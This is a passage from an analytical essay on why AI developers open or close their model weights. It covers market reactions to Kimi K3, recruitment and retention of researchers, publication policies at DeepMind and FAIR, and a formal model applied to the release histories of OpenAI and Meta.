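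The episode also counts against the idea that only strong developers release models openly. Meta released a model that disappointed people, and they learned about its quality from the tests, not from Meta's willingness to publish it.

*Life After Llama* reports that critics also alleged that Llama 4's training data contained answers to the benchmarks. Outsiders can look for signs of this by writing new questions of the same difficulty and checking whether the score drops. A large drop would be suspicious, but they would need the training data to confirm the cause. Meta later reorganised its AI laboratories and spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI. Muse Spark was its first new model after that.

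### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and published the weights ten days later, whereas R1's weights and service were released together. The gap makes it a little easier to see what K3's service and weights each contributed.

Investors reacted to K3 before its weights were released. Fortune (2026) reported that on launch day, shares fell by 7% at the chip manufacturer TSMC, which had just announced a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit, and by 9% at SoftBank, which many investors treat as a stand-in for OpenAI. Nvidia was down 1.2% by early afternoon. A sell-off in chip shares had already begun, so K3 caused only part of these falls. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) quotes an analyst at the trading firm IG who said that $314 billion had disappeared from valuation estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company had listed shares,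 so that figure is much less reliable than a fall in a market price.

Outsiders already had some evidence by then. Quartz (2026) reported that in Arena's blind comparisons, developers preferred K3 to all the leading American models for building the visible parts of websites and apps, and that it matched GPT-5.6 Sol on general text. The developers had tested K3 as a hosted service, just as they would test a closed model. But investors also knew that the weights were coming. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* mentions Moonshot's promise to publish them by 27 July and quotes an investment manager on what people could do with a free download. Share prices may have reflected both the test results and the expected release.

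The largest fall was at Z.ai, another developer of open-weight models, whose shares lost as much as 30%. MiniMax's shares lost as much as 16%. Both companies' models were as good as they had been the day before, and anyone could still download and test them. Goldman Sachs attributed the falls to worries about prices and about how long any Chinese developer could stay ahead, according to The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment* (2026). A company that has proved its ability with one model has to prove it again when a competitor publishes a better one.

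Nvidia's 1.2% fall was much smaller than its 17% fall in January 2025. K3 was a much stronger model than R1, so the difference can't be due to capability alone. Investors had already seen a Chinese open-weight model come close to the leaders. K3 was also expensive by Chinese standards. The Standard gives a blended price of $2.30 per million tokens, compared with $1.40 for Qwen 3.7 Max and $0.90 for GLM-5.2. A fall in share prices mostly reflects how far the news differed from what investors expected, so it is a poor measure of a model's capability.

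When Moonshot AI published K3's weights on 27 July, the response came from engineers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said it drew more than 4,000 likes in 30 minutes, the fastest growth in the site's history. Huawei, Alibaba and several American hosting companies had K3 running on their systems the same day. Likes show little more than interest, but a company that gets the model to work on its own chips has checked that the file is what Moonshot said it was.

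Moonshot also released some of the software behind K3, which let outsiders check more of its claims. One piece, FlashKDA, speeds up the stage in which the model reads a prompt. Moonshot said FlashKDA ran 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast as a baseline on Nvidia's H20 chip, and anyone with an H20 can test that. But testing Moonshot's claim that it trained K3 2.5 times as efficiently as the previous generation would require details of both training runs. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* noted at the launch that it was unclear which chips the company had used.

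Artzi wrote the day after the weights came out that public benchmarks had become a very poor measure of capability, and that it would become clear over the next few weeks how far the gap had really closed. K3 did well on later tests. Its DeepSWE score nearly matched Claude Fable 5's, which is good evidence that it is capable at software engineering.

Moonshot said it released the weights to make advanced AI easier to obtain, encourage innovation, and give users more control over their data. Proving its own ability wasn't among its stated reasons, but the company had an obvious interest in doing so. A person familiar with its plans told the newspaper 每日经济新闻 on 22 July that Moonshot expected to close a funding round soon at a valuation of $31.5 billion, then seek another at $50 billion before listing its shares. It would have wanted investors to think well of K3 whether or not it published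 the weights.

After K3's launch, Elon Musk's competing company xAI said it was starting to train a model with 2 trillion weights, with the aim of beating K3. This may be the most convincing endorsement of K3 because, unlike praise, a training run of that size costs a lot of money.

### Do developers release models to gain recognition?

Some developers say so. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects, including Meta's Llama, Ai2's Olmo and smaller efforts in Poland, Thailand and Norway. They chose some of the most active projects from the 250 most downloaded models on Hugging Face that met their criteria, then added community projects that this method had missed. One researcher sorted the transcripts into themes, a second reviewed the sorting, and the interviewees checked the findings.

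Recognition came up as both a social and an economic motive. A developer from BigScience, a volunteer project that Hugging Face coordinated, said that laboratories release models "to get recognition and to shape the narrative" about who is best. A developer at SCB 10X, the venture arm of a Thai bank, said that if a company keeps its model internal, "no one will know how good your model is." This is the disclosure theory, but the developer was comparing release with a model that outsiders couldn't use at all, and an API would also have let outsiders judge the model.

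Linåker and colleagues don't report how many of the 17 mentioned recognition or how it ranked against other motives. They acknowledge that interviewees may have remembered events wrongly or presented themselves in a good light, and that the sample favours successful, well-known projects. Developers who wanted to look good would probably talk about widening access to AI rather than becoming famous, so it seems safe to believe those who admitted to seeking recognition. The sample is less useful for understanding the companies with the most at stake, because it did not include DeepSeek or Moonshot and many of the projects were non-profit or public. One of the study's four authors also works for Hugging Face, which took part in the study and depends on people sharing models.

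### Do investors reward openness?

The best evidence comes from ordinary software. Conti, Peukert and Roche (2025), in *Beefing IT Up for Your Investor?*, linked records of 160,065 American start-ups to their activity on GitHub, where programmers share code. They matched companies that used GitHub with similar ones that didn't, and compared how each group's chance of raising money changed over time. Early-stage start-ups became substantially more likely to get funding after they began engaging with open source communities. The relationship was weaker for companies that used GitHub only for internal work.

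Conti and colleagues found signs that start-ups gained knowledge from the communities, which helped them build a product that investors would pay for. They favour this explanation over the idea that the start-ups were rewarded for showing ability. An earlier version of the study, presented by Roche (2021), found a pattern that fits both explanations. Start-ups became more active on GitHub in the twelve months before their first funding round and less active in the twelve months after it. A company that wanted to impress investors might well behave like that. However, the activity that grew most was the use of other people's technology, which is a poor way for a company to show off its own.

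Start-ups also benefited more if their technology was novel and less if they faced heavy competition, perhaps because rivals could use what they shared. Emery, Lim and Ye (2024), in *The Private Value of Open-Source Innovation*, likewise found that publicly listed companies with more competitors generally got less value from their open source projects. They estimated the average project's value to its owner at $842,000, about 15% of what DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run alone.

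## Does openness help a developer hire and keep researchers?

Founders of AI companies described openness as a recruiting tool before there were large language models to release. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman about how much of its work the laboratory should share. Sutskever expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". But he considered sharing everything right "in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". The exchange became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprints it.

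OpenAI had no valuable model to give away in 2016, so Sutskever must mainly have meant papers and code. Developers now decide separately whether to publish papers and whether to release weights, and there is much better evidence that publishing papers attracts researchers than that releasing weights does.

DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng discussed openness and recruitment in a 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He said that DeepSeek lost nothing by it, because rivals catch up with closed companies anyway, and that technical people get a great sense of accomplishment when others follow their work. In his view, DeepSeek's team and its accumulated know-how protected the company. But when the interviewer asked how DeepSeek would remain the top choice for people who work on language models, Liang said that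 the best people want to solve the hardest problems, and didn't mention openness.

Liang apparently returned to the subject in May 2026, when he met DeepSeek's first outside investors. According to a translation on the blog kuber.studio, he called the team's stability the company's biggest core interest and added, "you could even say it is the only core interest." He also said that open source and low prices give employees a sense of accomplishment and hold the organisation together.

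These quotations come from a leaked recording that Liang has not confirmed, and the blog relied on machine transcription and translation. The English version from the Chinese news site 36Kr inflates the sums of money tenfold. The Low Down, a newsletter that translated part of the transcript, puts the funding round at 50 billion yuan, 40% of it from Liang. ChinaTalk reports that Liang was so angry about the leak that he paused a further funding round, which suggests that the recording is genuine. Even if it is, he was trying to impress investors, and a founder in that position would probably describe his staff as loyal.

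### What a researcher gains from working in the open

Researchers whose employer publishes can show their work to the next employer, while those who work on a secret system can describe the results only vaguely, and outsiders can't check them. For this purpose, a paper helps researchers more than a release of weights does, because only the paper names them. People who work on an open-weight model become known mainly if the developer also publishes a technical report or lets them discuss the work in public.

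Researchers may also like to see people use what they made. In the leaked transcript, Liang said that DeepSeek once cut the price of a model to a quarter, and that many employees cheered in the company's group chat. This suggests that they cared about how many people could use the model. If so, a closed developer with a cheap and popular API could give its staff much of the same satisfaction.

Openness can also help a developer find recruits who need less training because they have already adapted its models and know its tools. However, outsiders rarely contribute to the released models, so a developer has fewer chances to judge their work than in an ordinary software project. The chance to do open research can also attract recruits. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, one of the researchers behind Ai2's Olmo models describes how he met a member of the team at a conference in 2023, realised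 that he could do much better open research at Ai2, and didn't hesitate when the offer came.

The drawback is that competitors can also see who did good work. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the British firm Zeki Data used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. A competitor could compile a shorter list from the names on a few papers.

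DeepSeek seems to have noticed this risk. ChinaTalk reports that Liang doesn't want anyone to glorify individual researchers and insists that the company consists of "regular people". In the 2024 interview, he credited a young researcher with the idea for one of DeepSeek's best-known innovations, a way of reducing the memory a model needs, but didn't name the researcher. According to kuber.studio, investors in the 2026 round reportedly had to agree not to poach DeepSeek's researchers or fund companies they might start. Liang may believe that openness makes people want to stay, but he doesn't appear to rely on it.

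### Do researchers accept lower pay in return?

If researchers value openness, an open employer should be able to pay them less. But comparing salaries across researchers can easily suggest the opposite, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom to publish. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) avoided this problem by comparing several job offers made to the same person.

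Suppose two biologists each have two offers:

| | Offer that allows publishing | Offer that forbids it | What publishing is worth to this person | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger biologist | $90,000 | $100,000 | $15,000 | Publishing |
| Weaker biologist | $63,000 | $70,000 | $5,000 | No publishing |

For both biologists, the right to publish meant accepting 10% less pay. But the job taken with publishing paid $90,000 and the one taken without it paid $70,000, so comparing only those two jobs would wrongly suggest that open employers pay more.

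Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a lecture at MIT, sets out the theory behind Stern's test. Let $S$ be 1 if an employer lets its scientists take part in open science and 0 if it doesn't. A scientist of ability $\gamma$ then earns

$$w = \gamma\beta_0 + \gamma(\varphi\beta_s - \alpha_s)S$$

Here $\beta_0$ is what a unit of ability is worth to any employer, $\beta_s$ is the extra value the employer gets from open science, $\varphi$ is the share of that extra value that goes to the scientist, and $\alpha_s$ is how much the scientist enjoys taking part. If open science makes a scientist worth $40,000 more and half of that goes into the salary, pay rises by $20,000. If the scientist would also give up $50,000 to take part, the employer can offer $30,000 less. If pay is lower where openness is higher, then scientists value taking part in open science more than their share of any productivity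 gain.

Stern found that open employers offered less pay than other employers offered the same person. His main sample consisted of 164 offers to 66 biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral job and had more than one offer. The result held when he left out universities, but open employers did not appear to pay less when he compared offers across different people. As Williams notes, the result depends on the assumption that open employers don't differ in other ways that affect pay.

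Stern's findings apply only partly to AI. He recorded whether employers allowed scientists to publish, how strongly they encouraged it, and whether they let scientists continue their own research projects. None of these is the same as giving away a product. He also compared base salaries, but AI researchers can get much of their pay in shares. His sample was small and included only early-career biologists.

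*The Price of Silence*, a later survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that they varied widely in how much extra pay they would want if an employer restricted publishing, and some would want none. Abler and better-trained scientists wanted more, which may help an open laboratory hire the best people. But scientists who valued publications mainly for helping them get their next job wanted less than those who wished to advance knowledge, so a closed laboratory could hire the career-minded ones for fairly little extra pay.

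Some of the pay discount at young AI companies may have nothing to do with openness. ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job* reports that high-ability graduates at start-ups earned roughly 20% less than their peers at established firms. These graduates valued autonomy and the chance to work on the newest technology, which a closed start-up can also offer.

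### When a rival offers ten times as much

In the summer of 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg often made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*. He had told investors the year before that openness helped Meta recruit, but the company evidently didn't expect openness alone to be enough.

Suppose a researcher could earn $500,000 a year at a closed laboratory but would accept $400,000, 20% less, at an open one. With 200 such researchers, the open laboratory saves $20 million a year, which is valuable to a small company. Then a rival offers one of them $5 million a year. If the researcher would always give up 20% for openness, the open laboratory has to pay $4 million to keep them. If they would only ever give up $100,000, it has to pay $4.9 million. Either way, it must raise this researcher's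 pay at least tenfold, and colleagues will probably hear about it.

The calculation would change if money mattered less to researchers as they got richer, but that may not be true for everyone. A financial adviser to newly wealthy technology workers told Axios (*AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026) that even very successful clients often ask what would happen if their income stopped.

OpenAI met a milder version of this problem in its first week. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote of the draft announcement that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent." The draft promised to spread AI technology as broadly as possible and admitted that the pay was low. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* records that OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries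 from $175,000 to $275,000 the next day and asked the team to promise to ignore other offers. Altman thought the mission already motivated the whole team, but he didn't want to depend on it.

By February 2016, OpenAI was offering recruits a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. One candidate earned $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in shares that he would receive over time. He was close to accepting but worried about the pay cut, which would have been more than 60%, far larger than the 20% in the example. Openness cannot have been the only reason to consider such a cut, though. Another of OpenAI's recruits had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory, which also let its researchers publish. Unlike Facebook, OpenAI offered a non-profit mission, a particular group of colleagues, and the excitement of something new.

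Musk's advice when Brockman asked about pay was "Let's go higher."

### Who keeps their staff?

If openness kept researchers from leaving, Meta should have retained them well while it was releasing the weights of its Llama models. The best-known retention figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025). TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains that these figures show how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later. Zeki's figures, which Nolan reports, compare how many researchers and engineers joined each company with how many left.

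| Developer | Its strongest models at the time | Still there after two years | Arrivals per departure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Closed | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | Closed | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | Open-weight | 64% | 3 (2025) |

SignalFire found that the developer with the most open models kept the smallest share of its staff, while Anthropic, which releases no weights, kept the largest. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse.

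A comparison of only four companies is weak evidence that openness drives people away. The Meta figure may not describe AI researchers at all. SignalFire (2026) left Meta out of its analysis of AI laboratories the following year because LinkedIn doesn't list the company's AI staff separately. The result also depends on which companies Meta is compared with. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported in August 2025 that two engineers had joined Meta for each one who left, which put it ahead of other large technology companies. A retention rate also doesn't separate dismissals from resignations.

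The ratio of arrivals to departures has a different weakness, which is that it rises when a company grows. If a laboratory grows by a fraction $g$ in a year and loses a fraction $q$ of its starting staff, the ratio is

$$R = \frac{g+q}{q}$$

Nolan puts annual growth in research and engineering staff at 152% for Anthropic and 27% for DeepMind. If each lost 10% of these staff every year, growth alone would give Anthropic about 16 hires per departure and DeepMind about 4. Growth could therefore account for much of the difference between Anthropic's ratio of 22 and DeepMind's ratio of 2.

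Money surely explains some of the rest. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan about cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, and about shares in OpenAI and Anthropic that could become very valuable once those companies went public. Fortune (2025) reports that companies were trying to keep researchers with strict non-compete clauses as well as high pay. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached. He said his employees were staying anyway. If he was right, something other than salary can keep people at a laboratory, and at Anthropic it can't have been the release of weights.

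Location also makes the comparison harder. In 2022–23, DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26, its share had fallen to 18.6%, and Anthropic and Mistral had gained most from the decline. Mistral's openness may have attracted some of its hires, but so may the chance to work at a growing AI company in Europe. Anthropic gained in the same region without releasing any weights.

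These comparisons don't include DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the most about openness and staff. Even with good data, its case would be hard to interpret. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't do overtime* (Royle, 2026) reports from the leaked transcript that employees have no performance targets and can use about half of their working time as they like. Liang said in 2024 that anyone on the team could use the company's chips without asking for approval. Researchers used to China's twelve-hour working days might choose such an employer even if it never released a model.

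### Departures from Qwen and Ai2

Alibaba's Qwen models were among the most popular open-weight models in the world, with more than a billion downloads by March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *The Alibaba Engineer Behind Qwen Who Walked Away* (2026). Qwen's technical lead, Lin Junyang, resigned on 3 March, a day after the team released several small Qwen 3.5 models. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead* reports that the head of post-training, which includes fine-tuning, left the same day. The head of Qwen's coding work had gone to Meta in January.

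Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* points to a reorganisation, fights over resources and pressure to make money as reasons for the resignation. Willison (2026), in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, thought Alibaba might have triggered it by putting a new recruit from Google in charge, but could not confirm this. Nobody seems to have blamed a lack of openness. A researcher who has gained a worldwide reputation from open models is in a position to leave when such disputes arise.

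Lin had that reputation. Developers abroad posted tributes, and an executive at ByteDance called him "at least a USD 100 million talent", according to KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*. That was one person's opinion, not an offer, but a competitor would probably struggle to put any price on the leader of a secret project whose work it had never seen.

Companies can lose well-known people even without open releases, and they can use the law to resist. Caixin Global's *Alibaba's AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) reports that when Zhou Chang, an earlier technical head of Alibaba's large models, joined ByteDance in 2024, Alibaba began arbitration over his non-compete agreement. Some people who stay may not be free to leave, which is another reason not to infer too much from retention figures.

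The damage to Qwen was probably smaller than people feared. An investor told 36Kr that losing the whole group could set Qwen back six months to a year, but by July Alibaba was already selling Qwen 3.7 Max.

Ai2 is a stronger test because it publishes much more than Alibaba does. GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team* reports that at least ten former Ai2 staff have joined Microsoft, including former chief executive Ali Farhadi and the core of the Olmo team. Their departures suggest that even complete openness is not enough to keep researchers.

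Money seems to have been the main problem. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reports that Ai2's funder was moving from general annual support to funding individual proposals, and that people familiar with the change expected it to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. A spokesperson for the funder said Ai2's work and mission remained the same. Researchers who wanted to train large models could reasonably doubt that Ai2 could pay for the computing. They may have cared about openness as much as ever and left because they no longer expected to do the open work they had come for.

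The institute has continued without them. Ai2 released new open training software for large models in October 2026.

Computing power affects researchers' skills as well as their satisfaction. In the leaked transcript, Liang said that China's researchers were as talented as America's but developed more slowly because they had fewer chips and so ran fewer experiments. An ambitious researcher might accept less freedom to publish in order to run larger experiments.

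### When a laboratory restricts its papers

DeepMind and FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, both tightened their rules on publishing papers in the mid-2020s. Comparing each laboratory before and after the change should show more clearly how openness affects hiring and retention than comparing different companies would, because the laboratory and many of its staff stayed the same.

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically important generative AI papers. Researchers found it harder to publish techniques that competitors could use or findings that made Google's products look bad. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. Nolan reports that about 12 people joined DeepMind for each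 person who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about 2 did in the third quarter of 2026.

But Google also organised DeepMind more tightly around Gemini, its commercial AI model, during those years. A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." They might have left even if they had been free to publish all their papers.

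If the rules were an important cause, DeepMind should have lost more people in generative AI, where the embargo applied, than in other fields. There is slight evidence of this. Over twelve months, specialists in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of recruits. Nolan calls this a net loss, which is misleading if Zeki compared only the shares. With two arrivals per departure, DeepMind would lose about 19 of these specialists and gain about 31 for every 100 people who left. Their number probably rose, even if their share of the staff fell. Competitors also wanted these specialists badly, so the same pattern could have arisen under the old rules.

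The losses from AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, are less surprising than they look. Of the 29 named authors of the 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, 13 have since left. If DeepMind kept 78% of any group over every two years, as it did with the recruits in SignalFire's data, then after five years it would have kept

$$0.78^{2.5} \approx 54\%$$

That means an expected loss of 46%, close to the actual loss of 45% (13 out of 29). The estimate may be too high because recruits often leave sooner than established staff. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic in June 2026, and two of the other authors soon followed.

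At FAIR, Meta added an extra review before its researchers could publish. Six people familiar with the matter told The Information that some members saw this as restricting a freedom they had previously had. Yann LeCun, who co-founded the laboratory in 2013, was so bothered by the changes that he mused to colleagues about giving up his post as chief scientist. This is good evidence that the rules made people unhappy, but weaker evidence about how many would leave over them, because Meta was also pressing the laboratory to contribute more to its products.

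Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can make AI systems fail, gives the clearest account of leaving over publication rules. In March 2025, he explained in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that he was leaving DeepMind, after seven years at Google, because getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He believed that research on security flaws should be open by default and that scientific papers shouldn't read like press releases or legal documents. He said he had been able to publish only because he was willing to push his papers through regardless of the rules.

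Carlini went to Anthropic, which keeps its weights private. As he understood its policy, Anthropic published its safety research because everybody needed it, but not its work on training better models and designing products. That was enough for him, and he seems not to have minded that the models stayed closed.

He had more open alternatives, including a new security non-profit, for which he had potential funders, and a university post, which he briefly considered. He chose Anthropic mainly because he thought he could have more influence at a company that trains large models, where he might affect their design before release. After more than twenty hours of conversations with its staff, he believed they would let him publish, though he acknowledged that another recruit might not get the assurances he had received.

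## Why do developers open their models and then close them?

Carlini's new employer has never published its models' weights, but several other developers have changed their policy, some more than once. A common explanation is that followers open their models and leaders close them, because a leader gives up more by releasing its best model. If this is right, companies will close their models as they reach the frontier and open them again if they fall behind.

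OpenAI and Meta have switched between open and closed releases often enough to test this explanation. Their histories only partly fit it, perhaps because a developer's rank matters less than how it makes money and how easily its customers could leave.

### When openness loses a customer

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) work out how open a developer should be if it expects a competitor. Their theory has three firms and two periods. The incumbent is a developer that already sells access to an AI model. The deployer adapts that model into a product, such as a coding assistant, and pays the incumbent a fee for each unit of use. The entrant is another developer, whose model becomes available in the second period.

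The incumbent's openness, $\eta_1$, covers everything that makes its model easier to adapt, including weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. In the first period, the deployer pays

$$C_1 = \frac{cQ_1^2}{1+\eta_1}$$

to adapt the model to quality $Q_1$, where $c$ sets the general level of costs. People use a better product more, and in the theory use simply equals quality. Openness therefore raises the incumbent's fee income at first.

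The drawback is that openness also helps the entrant, because the deployer can reuse published tools and knowledge when it switches. In the second period, adaptation costs

$$\frac{cQ_2^2}{(1+\eta_1)(1+\tilde\eta_2)} \text{ with the entrant, and } \frac{cQ_2^2}{(1+kQ_1)(1+\eta_2)} \text{ with the incumbent.}$$

The number $k$ measures how much the deployer learns by using the incumbent's model, and this experience is worthless with the entrant's. Both developers open fully in the second period, since no later competitor threatens them, and both charge a low fee. The deployer therefore stays if

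$$kQ_1 \geq \eta_1$$

That is, its experience must be worth at least as much as the help that the incumbent's openness gives the entrant.

The incumbent has three strategies worth considering, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. Under Harvest, it opens its model fully, charges a high fee and lets the deployer leave. Under Defend, it keeps the high fee but limits openness so that the deployer stays. Under Dominate, it charges a low fee, so that the deployer gains enough experience to stay even if the incumbent is fairly open.

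In one of their examples, the deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5, $c$ is 1 and openness can't exceed 1.5. Suppose $k$ is 0.2. If the incumbent opens fully, the deployer uses 3.125 units and pays 7.81. It then leaves, because its experience is worth only 0.2 × 3.125 = 0.625. If the incumbent limits its openness to 0.33, the deployer uses only 1.67 units in the first period and pays 4.17. But it then stays and uses 7.5 units at the low fee, which adds 3.75. The incumbent earns 7.92 in total, slightly more than the 7.81 it earns by opening fully.

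The same calculation for weaker and stronger learning gives these incomes:

| Learning, $k$ | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | **7.81** | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | **7.92** | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | **9.00** | 1.29 |

An incumbent's openness falls and then rises again as its customers learn more. If they learn little, the incumbent has no future business with them to protect, so it can be open. If they learn a moderate amount, it can keep them by being less open. If they learn a lot, it can keep them and still be fairly open.

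Xu and colleagues assume that the two AI models are about equally capable, so this is not a theory of leaders and followers. It does show how a developer could change its policy without changing rank. They also assume that the entrant arrives whatever the incumbent does, and that the deployer doesn't plan ahead. In an extension, some of the deployer's experience also helps with the entrant's model, which makes it harder for the incumbent to keep the deployer. The extension seems closer to reality for many customers, who can move a program from GPT to Kimi with small changes.

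The assumption that only the incumbent collects the fee fits downloadable weights worst. Under Harvest, the incumbent opens fully and still charges 2.5, but in reality another host could take permissively licensed weights and sell access for 0.5. If the incumbent matched that price and kept the customer, it would earn 0.5 × 5.625 = 2.81 in the first period instead of 7.81. Even with $k$ at 0.1, it would then do better with Defend, where its openness would be 0.14, perhaps a well-documented API without the weights. So competition from hosts can be enough to keep a developer from releasing its weights, unless its licence requires hosts to pay it, as Kimi K3's does.

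Xu and colleagues also warn that a law requiring full openness could backfire, which they call an "openness trap". An incumbent that had been charging a low fee to build up its customer's experience would give up on keeping that customer and raise the fee. With $k$ at 0.25, first-period use would fall from 5.14 units to 3.13, but second-period use would rise. In this example, the loss outweighs the gain only if $k$ is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the theory covers. The trap therefore looks narrow here, and they leave out any safety benefits of disclosure.

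### OpenAI

Before OpenAI had anything to sell, its founders encouraged their researchers to publish, though Sutskever privately expected the laboratory to become less open. OpenAI wrote in its public 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would probably reduce how much it published.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a version with about a twelfth as many weights as the largest one. It explained in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) that people could use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

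OpenAI was a leader when it withheld GPT-2, which was among the best text generators in the world. But it sold no access to language models in 2019, so it had no sales to protect. It did need money, and withholding a model as too dangerous to publish is good publicity. It set up a profit-making arm that March and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July. Still, the safety explanation is more believable for GPT-2 than for anything OpenAI withheld later. The delay didn't achieve much, because Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published their own full-size version in August after training it with roughly $50,000 of cloud computing.

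OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3. In 2020 it began selling access through an API, and said it did so because the income would pay for research, the model was too large for most companies to run, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it. By the time it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had a clear lead and a popular paid product. OpenAI left the model's size, training data and computing power out of the technical report, citing both competition and safety. From 2020 onwards, openness would have reduced both OpenAI's income and its control over its models, and we can't tell from its stated reasons which mattered more.

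OpenAI partly reversed course on 5 August 2025, when it released two gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence. Sam Altman had said in January, soon after DeepSeek released R1, that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models. In the release announcement, the company mentioned smaller organisations and emerging markets that might lack the budget for closed models.

OpenAI had lost the open-weight market, though it had not fallen behind overall. DeepSeek and Alibaba were attracting developers with their open models, while OpenAI had released no new open-weight language model since GPT-2. OpenAI also gave up little by releasing gpt-oss. By its own account, the larger gpt-oss model roughly matched o4-mini, one of its smaller closed models. Two days later, it launched GPT-5, a stronger model that it kept closed.

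### Meta

Zuckerberg expected in 2024 that AI would remain so competitive that publishing a model "isn't giving away a massive advantage", according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*. Fortune (2025) quotes a moral claim from the same period, that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future". But Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that spring that Meta would stop releasing its models openly if their capabilities changed so much that doing so became irresponsible.

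By July 2025, after the disappointment of Llama 4, he was preparing people for a change. Superintelligence would bring new safety concerns, he wrote, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* contrasts this with the earlier years, when he had presented the open Llama models as what set Meta apart. Meta then switched between closed and open releases several times within a few months:

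| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights | Meta's position | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Withheld | Fourth on one index, with 52 points against 57 for the leaders | Safety |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion weights | Published, Apache 2.0 | Behind OpenAI and Anthropic, with Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier | Spreading power widely and keeping America ahead |
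| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Withheld | Claimed to match ChatGPT and Claude | Security and performance |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion weights | Published, with commercial limits | Claimed the best American open-weight model | Access for everyone |

Meta was a follower when it closed its model in April, which is hard to explain if only leaders close their models. Kahn (2026) reported that Muse Spark was competitive on many tasks but did not beat its rivals across the board, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) noted that the Llama models before it had a middling reception.

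A change in Meta's business is a better explanation. Xu and colleagues also consider a developer that owns the deployer and must use its own model. That developer opens its model fully, because its product can't switch to a competitor's. Meta resembled it in 2024, when it used Llama mainly inside its own apps and didn't depend on selling access. Meta now sells to outsiders too. It offers Muse Wonder through a paid API and a coding product, and reserves the stronger Muse Wonder Full for the coding product's subscribers (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Its outside customers could switch to a competitor or, if Meta published the weights, buy the same model from a cheaper host.

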